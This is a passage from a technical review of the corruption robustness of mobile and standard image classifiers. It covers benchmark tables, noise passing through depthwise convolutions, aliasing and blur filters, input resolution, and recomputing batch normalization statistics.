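| VGG-16 | 134.9 million | 1,498 | 97.0% | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.9 million | 1,266 | 97.8% | 0.75 | 97.8% |
| Swin-T | 27.6 million | 1,072 | 97.6% | 0.83 | 97.6% |

The networks' accuracies on clean images are within about two points of each other, so clean accuracy can't explain the spread in mCE. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, makes the fewest errors relative to the reference, and MnasNet makes the most. Under moderate noise, MnasNet's accuracy falls to 0.7%, about chance for 156 classes.

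Size alone does not explain that collapse, because SqueezeNet has fewer parameters than MnasNet but still recognizes 94.9% of the same noisy characters. On noisy ImageNet photographs, however, SqueezeNet does poorly.

Gaussian noise and shot noise account for nearly all of the mobile networks' disadvantage. Corruption error is a network's error divided by VGG-16's, and VGG-16's average error under Gaussian noise is only 13.9%. MnasNet's 99.2% error therefore gives it a corruption error of about 7, which raises its mean. Recalculating the mean from the published accuracies for the other eight corruptions gives EfficientNet-B0 the best score, about 0.70. ShuffleNetV2 scores about 0.86, ConvNeXt-Tiny 0.89 and MnasNet 0.97. On blurred characters, ShuffleNetV2 is much more accurate than ConvNeXt-Tiny, at 56% against 42% under Gaussian blur.

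EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny differ much less in plain accuracy than in mCE. Averaged over all ten corruptions, they recognize 68.6% and 68.8% of characters, while their mCE scores are 0.91 and 0.75. EfficientNet-B0 is also four times as fast.

### What a Pareto frontier proves

Preethi and colleagues summarize the relationship between speed and robustness with a Pareto frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network in the comparison is both faster and more robust. Six of the nine networks are on it. Someone choosing among the nine can rule out the other three, whatever balance of speed and robustness they want, because another network beats each of them on both measures: ConvNeXt-Tiny beats Swin-T, EfficientNet-B0 beats VGG-16, and ShuffleNetV2 beats MnasNet.

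Robustness falls as speed rises along any frontier, because a network that is worse than another on both measures is excluded. The frontier alone therefore does not prove that faster networks tend to be less robust. If speed and robustness were unrelated, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9, or about 2.8, of the nine networks would still be on the frontier. The rank correlation between throughput and mCE is a better test because it uses all nine networks. It is 0.92, so the faster networks in this benchmark tend to have higher mCE. Without Gaussian and shot noise, this tendency disappears, and the correlation is about −0.1.

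Membership of the frontier also changes with the definition of cost and the choice of test, as recalculations from the published figures show.

| Cost | Robustness score | Networks on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | mCE, all ten corruptions | ConvNeXt-Tiny, EfficientNet-B0, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, RegNetX, ShuffleNetV2 |
| Parameters | mCE, all ten corruptions | ConvNeXt-Tiny, Swin-T, EfficientNet-B0, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNetV2 |
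| Throughput | mCE, writers absent from training | ConvNeXt-Tiny, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, RegNetX, ShuffleNetV2 |
| Throughput | mCE without Gaussian and shot noise | EfficientNet-B0, ShuffleNetV2 |

Some of these changes depend on very small differences. With new writers, EfficientNet-B0 drops off because its mCE is 1.14 and GoogLeNet's is 1.13, but this difference of 0.01 is far smaller than the variation between test rounds. Throughput on a data-center processor may also be a poor predictor of speed on a phone, because MobileNetV2's advantage over ResNet-50 varied so much between the Jetson Nano and the Coral accelerator.

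*From Code to Field* also describes LCNN as Pareto-optimal, but its plot compares clean accuracy with mCE. LCNN is best on both, so the plot shows no conflict between them among those five networks. The plot doesn't include the amount of computation, so it can't show whether efficiency and robustness conflict.

A frontier also depends on which designs are compared, and a new design can move it, as EdgeNeXt-S does for networks with roughly 80% clean accuracy. Reducing one design's computation in steps, with suitable training at each size, would give evidence of a real trade-off if corrupted accuracy fell further than clean accuracy predicts. Tang and colleagues' width series for MobileNetV2 comes closest to this experiment, and the versions that needed less computation were not consistently less robust.

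## Effects of depthwise convolutions, downsampling and input resolution

Lower clean accuracy accounts for most of MobileNetV2's deficit to ResNet-50 on corrupted images, and the networks' building blocks could account for the rest. A 3×3 depthwise filter combines nine numbers, while a standard filter of the same width combines hundreds, so the depthwise filter can average out less noise. Mobile networks also shrink their grids with strided layers, which skip positions and can distort fine patterns. Knowing how each corruption changes an image's fine and coarse detail helps in judging both explanations.

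### Spatial frequency and the Fourier account

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how quickly its brightness changes across the image. A clear sky has low spatial frequencies, while hair, grass and film grain have high ones. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, which lets researchers measure how much each frequency contributes. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves and removes the high-frequency ones, and a high-pass filter does the reverse.

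In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted clean CIFAR-10 test images from their corrupted versions and measured the frequencies in the difference. Gaussian noise has about the same energy at every frequency. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise overwhelms their weaker high-frequency content. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

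Networks can learn from either low or high spatial frequencies. On ImageNet, they exceeded 30% accuracy when trained and tested on images that low-pass filtering had reduced to globs of color. With severe high-pass filtering, they exceeded 50%, using detail that people can barely see. Nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using such detail, even though noise and blur easily destroy it. Yin and colleagues also added waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to test images, and found that ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

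The most direct test of this explanation trained and tested ResNet-50 with a fixed filter in front of it. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
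| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 56.9% | 63.9% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Yin and colleagues generated these corruptions in memory, so the accuracies are not comparable with those on the stored ImageNet-C files. Most rows in the table fit the explanation. Removing high frequencies helps against noise, blur and pixelation but lowers accuracy in fog by 17 points, while removing low frequencies helps with fog and contrast changes. JPEG compression is an exception, because the low-pass network does worse on it even though JPEG mostly discards fine detail.

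Another experiment does not fit this account. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though this training should have prepared it for fog. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in photographs.

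These experiments used ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet, not mobile networks. If MobileNetV2 relied more on high frequencies than ResNet-50 does, it should fall further behind under blur and catch up in fog, and the opposite should happen if it relied more on low frequencies. In Kamann and Rother's street scenes, its deficit grew by a similar amount under defocus blur, Gaussian blur, fog and contrast changes, which a simple preference for high or low frequencies can't explain.

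### How noise passes through a filter

A filter computes a weighted sum. With inputs x₁ to xₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Suppose noise adds an independent random error to each input, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The error in the output is the same weighted sum of those errors. Multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add, so

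output noise variance = σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²).

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) calls the sum of squared weights the noise gain. For a depthwise filter with nine weights, the gain depends heavily on what the filter does. A filter that averages its inputs has nine weights of 1/9 and a gain of 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, so the standard deviation of the noise falls to a third of its original value. A filter that copies the central value has a gain of 1. An edge detector with a weight of 4 in the center and −1 at the four nearest positions has a gain of 16 + 4 = 20, so the standard deviation grows to about 4.5 times its original value.

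How much the noise matters depends on its size relative to the filter's response to the picture, so the gain alone doesn't measure the harm. Multiplying all the weights by ten, for example, makes both the noise and that response ten times larger.

A full 3×3 filter over C channels has 9C weights. If it averages all its inputs, each weight is 1/(9C), and the filter multiplies the noise variance by 9C × [1/(9C)]² = 1/(9C). With 64 channels, this factor is 1/576, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of 24. The depthwise averaging filter lets through 64 times as much noise variance, which is the simplest argument that depthwise convolutions make a network fragile.

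### Why the 1×1 layer weakens the argument

The comparison leaves out the 1×1 convolution that follows the depthwise filters. If this layer averages 64 filtered channels, with a weight of 1/64 for each, it multiplies the variance by 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64. The total gain is then 1/9 × 1/64 = 1/576, exactly that of the full filter. In general, let d(c,i) be the depthwise weights for channel c and p(c) the weight that the 1×1 layer gives that channel. Without an activation function in between, the gain of the two steps together is

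the sum over channels of p(c)² × [d(c,1)² + … + d(c,9)²].

A convolution split in two therefore still averages over as many numbers as before. Beyond the first layer, the channels share noise because they all derive from the same pixels. This limits the benefit of averaging across channels in both designs.

A depthwise separable convolution is less flexible than a standard one because all its output channels share one spatial filter for each input channel and differ only in how strongly they weight the result (Haase and Amthor, 2020, *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions*). A standard convolution can smooth a channel for one output and detect edges in it for another. MobileNetV2 partly avoids the shared-filter restriction by first expanding 64 channels into 384 mixtures, each with its own spatial filter. Standard convolutions, however, do not use all of their flexibility. In trained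 VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50 networks, Haase and Amthor found that a single 3×3 pattern, rescaled for each channel, explains about half of the variance within an average filter.

The position of the activation function may matter more. MobileNetV2 applies ReLU6 after the depthwise filter and before the 1×1 layer combines the channels, when the noise is still strong. Where the clean value is zero, ReLU6 removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, which leaves an average error of about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. In the averaging example, this is 0.4 × σ/3, or 0.13σ, in each channel, and averaging over channels can't remove it because it is positive in all of them. In a standard convolution, the activation acts after the filter has added up all 576 products, so the average error is only 0.4 × σ/24, or 0.017σ. A 1×1 layer with both positive and negative weights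 would reduce this difference.

This remains a hypothesis, and comparisons between whole networks don't consistently support it. SqueezeNet has no depthwise convolutions, yet it does worse than AlexNet under noise. MnasNet's collapse on noisy Tamil handwriting would fit a weakness in depthwise filters, but the most accurate network in the same test, ConvNeXt-Tiny, also uses depthwise convolutions. Its filters are 7×7, so they have 49 weights instead of the nine in a 3×3 filter.

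### Kernel size and pooling in the first layers

The noise calculation applies best to a network's first layer, because noise is independent between pixels only at the input. MobileNetV2 begins with a 3×3 convolution and ResNet-50 with a 7×7 one. If both averaged their inputs, MobileNetV2's filter would reduce the noise variance in each color channel to 1/9 of its original value and ResNet-50's would reduce it to 1/49, less than a fifth as much.

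Kim and colleagues prove that the gain of a smoothing filter is at most a constant divided by the square of its width. A trained first layer also contains edge detectors, which do not smooth, so the effect in practice has to be tested. They trained ResNet-50 with first-layer filters of different sizes on five small photo datasets of pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars. Larger filters gave higher accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. This supports the idea that a small first filter is a weakness, although they did not test any mobile networks.

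Kim and colleagues also draw on 1,174 pretrained models, but this evidence is weaker. They rank the models by accuracy before and after adding noise and treat a rise in rank as robustness, but the rise partly reflects a lower starting position. One of their examples is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, so its patch size plays the role of the first filter's width. The version with 32-pixel patches rises 506 places, compared with 375 for the version with 16-pixel patches. Yet the 32-pixel version is less accurate on noisy images, at 58.4% against 62.2%, and its accuracy drops by 16.5 points, nearly the same as the 16-pixel version's 16.9. With weights pretrained on a larger dataset, accuracy drops more as patches get larger, by 12.3 points for 8-pixel patches, 13.3 for 16-pixel patches and 15.4 for 32-pixel patches.

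The largest filter is not always the best. *First line of defense* (2024), which is mainly about adversarial attacks, also tests different first-layer filter sizes under Gaussian noise. A 5×5 filter is best at most noise levels, while a 15×15 filter does well when the noise is strong.

ResNet-50 follows its first convolution with max pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Noise makes the largest of several values too high on average, for the same reason that ReLU leaves a positive error. Average pooling doesn't introduce this bias, and over a window of k values it divides the noise variance by k. Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in ResNet-50-D, a variant that already uses average pooling in its later downsampling steps.

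| Test set | Clean, max pooling | Clean, average pooling | Noisy, max pooling | Noisy, average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% | 53.6% |
| Objects | 80.5% | 81.6% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| Aircraft | 68.8% | 69.6% | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Birds | 67.3% | 65.9% | 26.0% | 31.1% |
| Cars | 84.8% | 83.2% | 54.8% | 55.3% |

Changing this one layer adds 13 points on noisy aircraft images and less than one on clean ones. The gain on cars is half a point, smaller than the variation between training runs. Using average pooling in all the downsampling layers helped only slightly more than using it in the first stage, which suggests that early averaging matters most.

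MobileNetV2 downsamples with strided convolutions and has no max pooling, so the experiment doesn't count against mobile networks in particular. Kim and colleagues also tried keeping one fixed value from each window, which discards positions the way a stride does, and got lower accuracy than with average pooling on all five noisy test sets. A strided 3×3 convolution falls somewhere between these two methods, because it can learn to average values before discarding positions.

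### Aliasing in strided layers

A layer with a stride of two moves its filter two positions at a time, so its output has half the width and height of its input. Skipping positions can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, an effect known as aliasing. For example, keeping every second value in the row of stripes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, a uniform bright area. If the image shifts by one pixel, too little for a person to notice, the same operation gives 0, 0, 0, a uniform dark area.

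The usual remedy in signal processing is to blur before skipping values. If each value becomes a weighted average of itself and its two neighbors, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the row becomes 0.5 everywhere. Both samples are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The stripes are lost, but they no longer appear as a different pattern. Noise also varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, so aliasing could carry it into the coarse features that later layers depend on.

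Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added such blurring to several networks and retrained them on ImageNet. Besides accuracy, Zhang measured consistency, the share of images for which a network gives the same answer after two different shifts. The table shows results for the widest of the three blur filters, which spans five positions.

| Network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, with blur | Consistency, original | Consistency, with blur |
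|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |

MobileNetV2 has almost the same clean accuracy as VGG-16 but is less consistent, and blurring improves its consistency the least. One reason may be that Zhang left the first of its five strided convolutions unfiltered, because running that layer at full resolution would take too much computation. Zhang also left the ResNets' first strided convolutions unfiltered. The narrower blur filters raised MobileNetV2's clean accuracy slightly more than the wider ones did, to 72.6%.

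*Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) reports a similar partial improvement in a system that locates text in photographs. It identifies MobileNetV2's strided 3×3 convolutions as a source of aliasing, and uses blur or average pooling to restore some of the consistency lost under small image shifts. However, this consistency is different from accuracy on corrupted images.

Zhang tested corrupted images only with ResNet-50. Blurring lowered its mCE from 76.4 to 73.4 and raised its corrupted accuracy by 2.4 points. Accuracy rose by more than four points under Gaussian noise and pixelation, and by 3.5 under JPEG compression, but did not improve under motion blur or elastic stretching. The largest gains were on corruptions with a lot of high-frequency content, as the Fourier account would suggest. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.9 points. On the general line fitted to Taori and colleagues'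 data, that corresponds to about 1.6 points of corrupted accuracy, so only the remaining 0.8 points or so would count as a gain in effective robustness.

### Where blurring helps

Blurring at one place in a network can work better than blurring everywhere. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) tried fixed blur filters at different places in ResNet-50, which had a clean accuracy of 76.5% without them. Blurring at every convolution lowered accuracy to between 61% and 74%, depending on the filter. The best single place was the strided shortcut, where blurring raised accuracy to about 77.1%.

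Their explanation is that a 1×1 filter can't smooth its input, because it multiplies all spatial frequencies by the same amount and so can't remove the high ones before the stride skips positions. A 3×3 filter can learn to smooth somewhat, and a 7×7 filter can do it better. ResNet-50's strided shortcuts use 1×1 filters. In EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2, the blocks that shrink the grid contain depthwise filters and have no shortcut. By this reasoning, the mobile design is less exposed to aliasing than ResNet-50.

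The results on clean images agree, at least for EfficientNet-B0. Blur filters raised its accuracy by only 0.25 points, from 76.40% to 76.65%, while ResNet-50 gained about one point. But Zhang's MobileNetV2 gained nearly as much clean accuracy as ResNet-50, so mobile networks may not all benefit less. The two studies also differ in that Zhang blurs after the activation function, which smooths its output as well, while Vasconcelos and colleagues blur before it.

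On ImageNet-C, Vasconcelos and colleagues again tested only ResNet-50. Their filtered version has an mCE of 70.0, compared with 76.7 for the one that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. Blurring explains only part of that difference, because their own unfiltered ResNet-50, trained for twice as many epochs, scores 71.2. The fairest comparison is between two networks with the same training length and the same random transformations of the training images. Blurring lowered mCE from 67.4 to 65.5, a gain of about 1.5 points in accuracy on corrupted images, and lowered clean error from 22.8% to 21.6%. For that change in clean error, the general line predicts a gain of about two points on corrupted images. In this comparison, blurring made ResNet-50 a better classifier but not an unusually corruption-tolerant one.

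Blurring doesn't remove aliasing entirely either, because an activation function such as ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, which creates new high frequencies. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that when images differ from those seen in training, a one-pixel shift can still change the prediction of a network with blur filters, with a probability of up to 20%. Heavily corrupted images also differ from the training images, so blur filters may help least under heavy corruption, when a network most needs them.

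*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems. Hossain and colleagues found that deeper layers carry more high-frequency energy, so they let the network learn stronger blur filters with depth. Their activation function matches ReLU for small values, then levels off gradually. They report better results on corrupted images for VGG16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. MobileNetV2's ReLU6 also limits large values, but cuts them off abruptly at six, the kind of hard limit that Hossain and colleagues wanted to avoid.

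### Input resolution

Shrinking the input image is an easy way to save computation on a small device, but it removes fine detail, as a low-pass filter does. The loss matters most for distant objects, which cover only a few pixels even at full resolution.

Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, studied input resolution for cameras that watch for birds of prey near wind turbines. The study covers six networks, including MobileNetV4, a recent successor to MobileNetV2. Nishikawa trained each one 30 times at each of 14 image sizes, from 16 to 224 pixels wide, to tell six species apart.

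In one test, a network trained on 224-pixel images received images that had been shrunk and then enlarged back to 224 pixels, which blurred them. In the other, Nishikawa trained a network at the small size and fed it the small images directly. The table shows the smallest image width at which each network stayed within five points of its own accuracy at 224 pixels.

| Network | Trained at 224 pixels | Trained at the small size | Gain from retraining at 48 pixels |
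|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV4 | 112 | 80 | 18.0 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 112 | 96 | 15.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 128 | 80 | 19.6 points |
| ViT-S/16 | 80 | 96 | −3.1 points |
| DINOv2-L | 48 | 64 | −3.8 points |

MobileNetV4 tolerates lost detail about as well as ResNet-50. Without retraining, it needs 112 pixels and ResNet-50 needs 128, but the tested sizes were 16 pixels apart, so this is the smallest difference the study could detect. Convolutional networks and transformers differ more. DINOv2-L, a large transformer that learned its features without labels, tolerates much smaller images before retraining, but retraining makes it worse.

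Retraining affects the convolutional networks' accuracy far more than the choice of network does. At 16 pixels, retraining raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 24% to 72%. Much of the apparent inability to recognize small images therefore comes from the mismatch between training and use. Nishikawa cautions that the size of the grid inside the network also differs between the two procedures.

The measure is relative to each network's own accuracy, so it doesn't show which network is best in absolute terms. ResNet-50 at 112 pixels was the fastest configuration that reached 90% on the validation images, taking an estimated 1.85 milliseconds per bird on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. MobileNetV4 takes about 1.7 milliseconds at that size but falls short of 90%. Shrinking MobileNetV4's input from 224 to 80 pixels cuts its estimated time on this device from 2.65 to 1.42 milliseconds.

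Smaller inputs can improve accuracy on noisy images. Shrinking an image with proper smoothing averages several noisy pixels into one. Kim and colleagues calculate that going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about a third of the noise variance in each pixel. In their ResNet-50 experiments, accuracy under noise was higher at smaller input sizes. In nine of the twelve pairs of pretrained transformers in their main comparison, the version with the smaller input is more accurate on noisy images, although the version with the larger input is more accurate on clean ones. For one very small transformer, accuracy under noise is 40.3% with 224-pixel images and 30.5% with 384-pixel images.

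A mobile network might benefit in the same way. Halving the image width from 224 to 112 pixels would reduce the variance of independent pixel noise to about a quarter, while MobileNetV4 lost less than five points of accuracy on clean bird images at that size. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss would depend on the noise level and on how much of the image the object fills. Neither study tests a mobile network on noisy images at reduced resolution.

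### Bottlenecks, layer order and channel attention

MobileNetV2's narrow layers could either raise or lower its accuracy on corrupted images. Its shortcuts carry as few as 64 channels in the middle of the network, while ResNet-50's carry at least 256, so errors average out over fewer channels. But projecting 384 channels down to 64 keeps only 64 learned combinations, and some of what it discards may be noise. Haase and Amthor interpret the narrow layer as a way of building the mixing weights from a small set of shared patterns. Their experiments don't include corrupted images, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

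Haase and Amthor also changed the order of the layers, putting the 1×1 convolution before the depthwise one. Each of the earliest depthwise filters in the first MobileNet works on a single channel from the first layer, whereas in the reordered network it works on a mixture of all those channels. They report that their redesigned blocks improve accuracy by up to 13.7 points on datasets with very similar classes, with the same amount of computation. The arrangement of a mobile block therefore affects how well it learns, but this gain was measured on clean images.

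MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet also use channel attention, which averages each channel over the whole grid and passes the averages through a few extra layers to produce factors that strengthen or weaken each channel. On a 14×14 grid, averaging over the 196 positions would reduce the variance of independent, zero-mean noise to 1/196 of its original value. Fog and contrast changes affect large areas in the same way, so averaging wouldn't reduce them. If this arithmetic holds in a trained network, channel attention should be steadier under noise than in fog.

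Comparisons between existing networks can't confirm that channel attention helps with noise, because the networks differ in other ways too. EfficientNet-B0, which has channel attention, did far better on noisy Tamil characters than ShuffleNetV2, which doesn't. But EfficientNet-B0 is also much larger and uses a different activation function, Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

The activation function is probably not the reason for EfficientNet's better results on corrupted images. When Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smoother Swish in ResNet-50, its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 71.2 to 71.6, while its clean error fell slightly.

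Kamann and Rother changed individual parts of the DeepLabv3+ segmentation system and tested it on street scenes. Two parts helped against many corruptions. One was dilated convolutions, which spread a filter's weights over a wider area by leaving gaps between them. The other was a long-range link that carries early features to the end of the system. A wider view of the image seems useful when local detail is unreliable. But DeepLabv3+ adds these parts to its backbone, and MobileNetV2's standard block doesn't include them.

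### Which components experiments have isolated

An experiment isolates a component's effect if it changes only that component and retrains the network in the same way. Several of the studies do this, but most of them use ResNet-50, and most of those that use mobile networks test only on clean images.

| Component | Result on corrupted images | Result for mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filter size | Larger filters help ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise | None |
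| Average instead of max pooling | Up to 13 points more for ResNet-50-D under Gaussian noise | None; MobileNetV2 has no max pooling |
| Blur before downsampling | mCE falls by 2 to 3 for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy and shift consistency only |
| Swish instead of ReLU | No improvement for ResNet-50 | None |
| Order of depthwise and 1×1 layers | None | Clean accuracy only |
| Depthwise separable instead of standard convolutions | None | Clean accuracy only |
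| Width of the bottleneck | None | None |
| Channel attention | None | None |

The missing test for depthwise convolutions would be straightforward. Howard and colleagues' separable and standard versions of the first MobileNet have similar clean accuracy. Running such a pair on ImageNet-C would show whether the separable version loses more accuracy than the small difference on clean images predicts. Because the standard version is also much larger, the test would need a third network, with standard convolutions but fewer channels, to separate the effect of convolution type from that of network size.

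## Batch normalization statistics under corruption

Batch normalization follows almost every convolution in MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, and it normalizes activations using means and variances that stay fixed after training. If fog or noise shifts the activations so that these statistics no longer match them, a network could lose accuracy even though its filters still respond to useful features. This explanation is easy to test because an experimenter can replace the stored statistics without retraining the network.

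### How fog and noise change a channel

During training, batch normalization takes all of a channel's values, across every position and every image in a batch, and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then turns each value z into

γ × (z − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are a learned scale and shift. After training, the network uses averages of μ and σ gathered over the training images, so that its answer for one image doesn't depend on the others.

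A convolution is a weighted sum, so the effect of a simple corruption on the first layer is easy to calculate. If fog multiplies every pixel value by a and adds b, a filter whose weights sum to W outputs az + bW instead of z. The channel's mean therefore changes from μ to aμ + bW, and its standard deviation from σ to aσ. Independent, zero-mean pixel noise of variance v² doesn't change the mean but raises the variance to σ² + Gv², where G is the filter's noise gain, the sum of its squared weights. Later layers receive inputs that have already shifted, and ReLU converts some of the extra variance into a higher mean.

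If a channel outputs 8 at half of its positions and 12 at the other half on clean images, training stores a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, batch normalization maps these outputs to −1 and 1, and ReLU turns them into 0 and 1.

Fog with a = 0.5 and bW = 9 changes the outputs to 13 and 15. Normalizing these with the stored statistics gives 1.5 and 2.5. ReLU lets both through, so the next layer receives 1.5 where it should receive zero. The foggy outputs have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalizing with this mean and deviation instead gives −1 and 1, the same as on clean images.

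Noise is harder to undo. If it adds 5 to the variance, the variance rises from 4 to 9 while the mean stays at 10. Recomputing σ as 3 restores the overall spread, but it shrinks the useful difference between the two values by a third, along with the noise. New statistics can return a channel to the range the next layer was trained on, but they can't recover detail hidden by noise.

### Recomputing the statistics on corrupted images

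Benz and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-C with PyTorch's pretrained networks. For each corruption and severity, they recomputed the batch normalization means and variances from 32 unlabeled corrupted images and left the learned weights unchanged.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, recomputed statistics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 32.9% | 41.8% | 8.9 points |
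| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 39.2% | 48.7% | 9.5 points |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 million | 47.6% | 54.7% | 7.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88.8 million | 47.1% | 53.9% | 6.8 points |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 127 million | 46.3% | 51.7% | 5.4 points |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 144 million | 35.4% | 45.5% | 10.1 points |

When their batch normalization statistics are recomputed on corrupted images, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each recover about a quarter of the 36.9 points of accuracy they lose to corruption. Using more images helps a little. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 50.7% by using all 50,000 images for each corruption and severity. Wrong statistics therefore cause part of the accuracy drop, but most of it has other causes.

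The same procedure did not improve accuracy on clean ImageNet images or on ImageNetV2, as expected if the gain comes from correcting a shift. On ImageNet-C, the mean and variance have to be corrected together. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 29.0% when Benz and colleagues corrected only the mean, and to 23.4% when they corrected only the variance.

The benefit also varies by corruption. For a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3, new statistics raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33.4% to 62.3%, while training on that noise gave 87.6%. But new statistics lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 82.6% under brightness changes and from 76.1% to 68.8% under JPEG compression. When the stored statistics are nearly right, the sampling error in a 32-image estimate may outweigh the benefit of the correction. Schneider and colleagues used many more images and improved ResNet-50 on all fifteen ImageNet-C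 corruptions.

Removing batch normalization doesn't solve the problem. Group normalization computes its statistics within each image, over groups of channels, and stores none. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 with group normalization has an mCE of 72.4, which is better than the 76.7 with batch normalization but worse than the 62.2 with batch normalization and new statistics. They suggest that networks without batch normalization undergo a similar shift, which is harder to correct because there are no stored statistics to replace.

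### Small networks do not clearly suffer more

Correcting the statistics leaves most of the gap between small and larger networks, so wrong statistics do not seem to be the main reason that small networks do worse. With corrected statistics, ResNet-18's deficit to ResNet-50 grows slightly, from 6.3 points to 6.9. Its deficit to ResNeXt-101 shrinks from 14.2 points to 12.1, so about 85% of it remains.

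On ImageNet-C, the gains follow starting accuracy more closely than model size. The three networks that start below 40% all gain more than the three that start above 46%. Benz and colleagues observe that the smaller models gain slightly more, but VGG-19 gains the most and has the most parameters of any network in their table. On CIFAR-100-C, by contrast, a Wide ResNet gains 12.3 points and the much smaller ResNet-20 gains 5.6.

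Schneider and colleagues tested 25 networks from PyTorch's collection, including the mobile networks MobileNetV2, MnasNet and ShuffleNetV2. With batch normalization statistics from 2,000 images, mCE fell in every family, typically by about 10 points. Benz and colleagues measured a similar drop of 11.0 points for ResNet-18, so the mobile networks don't stand out. Schneider and colleagues plot the individual results but don't give the numbers, so there could still be a difference of a few points.

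*Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a far larger gain for MobileNetV2, whose error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 fell from 81.2% to 28.1%. The method recomputed the statistics and also adjusted γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident, using batches of 200 images. Three larger networks gained less than 7 points on average from the same method, but unlike MobileNetV2, they had been specially trained to resist corruption.

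The starting error of 81.2% is also suspiciously close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. A later benchmark, *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025), reports 26.9% accuracy for an unadapted ResNet-26 under severity-5 Gaussian noise, one of the hardest corruptions. Bhardwaj and colleagues' MobileNetV2 averages only 18.8% accuracy over all fifteen corruptions. Its batch normalization statistics were evidently badly wrong for these images, but one trained copy with such low initial accuracy can't show that the design is especially sensitive.

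### Memory and time on small computers

Test-time adaptation changes a network while it is in use, without labels. Recomputing the statistics needs only ordinary passes through the network. Adjusting γ and β, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, also needs backpropagation, which works backward through the layers to find how each parameter affects the result. Backpropagation requires the device to keep intermediate values for every image in the batch.

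Adapting batch normalization is a particular problem for MobileNetV2, which has about 34,100 batch normalization parameters, compared with 9,600 in ResNet-18, because its blocks widen to so many channels. Bhardwaj and colleagues identify these parameters as the bottleneck. On the GPU of an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX board, MobileNetV2 classified a batch of 200 images in 0.25 seconds without adaptation. Recomputing the statistics raised the time to 2.95 seconds, and adjusting γ and β as well raised it to 8.28 seconds.

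Dong, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTTA*, measured the resources adaptation uses on a much weaker computer, the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W. The table includes Tent, a widely used method that adjusts γ and β by backpropagation. The last row is Dong and colleagues' own method, which adapts to one image at a time without backpropagation.

| Method | Batch size | MobileNetV2, memory | MobileNetV2, time per image | ResNet-18, memory | ResNet-18, time per image |
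|---|---|---|---|---|---|
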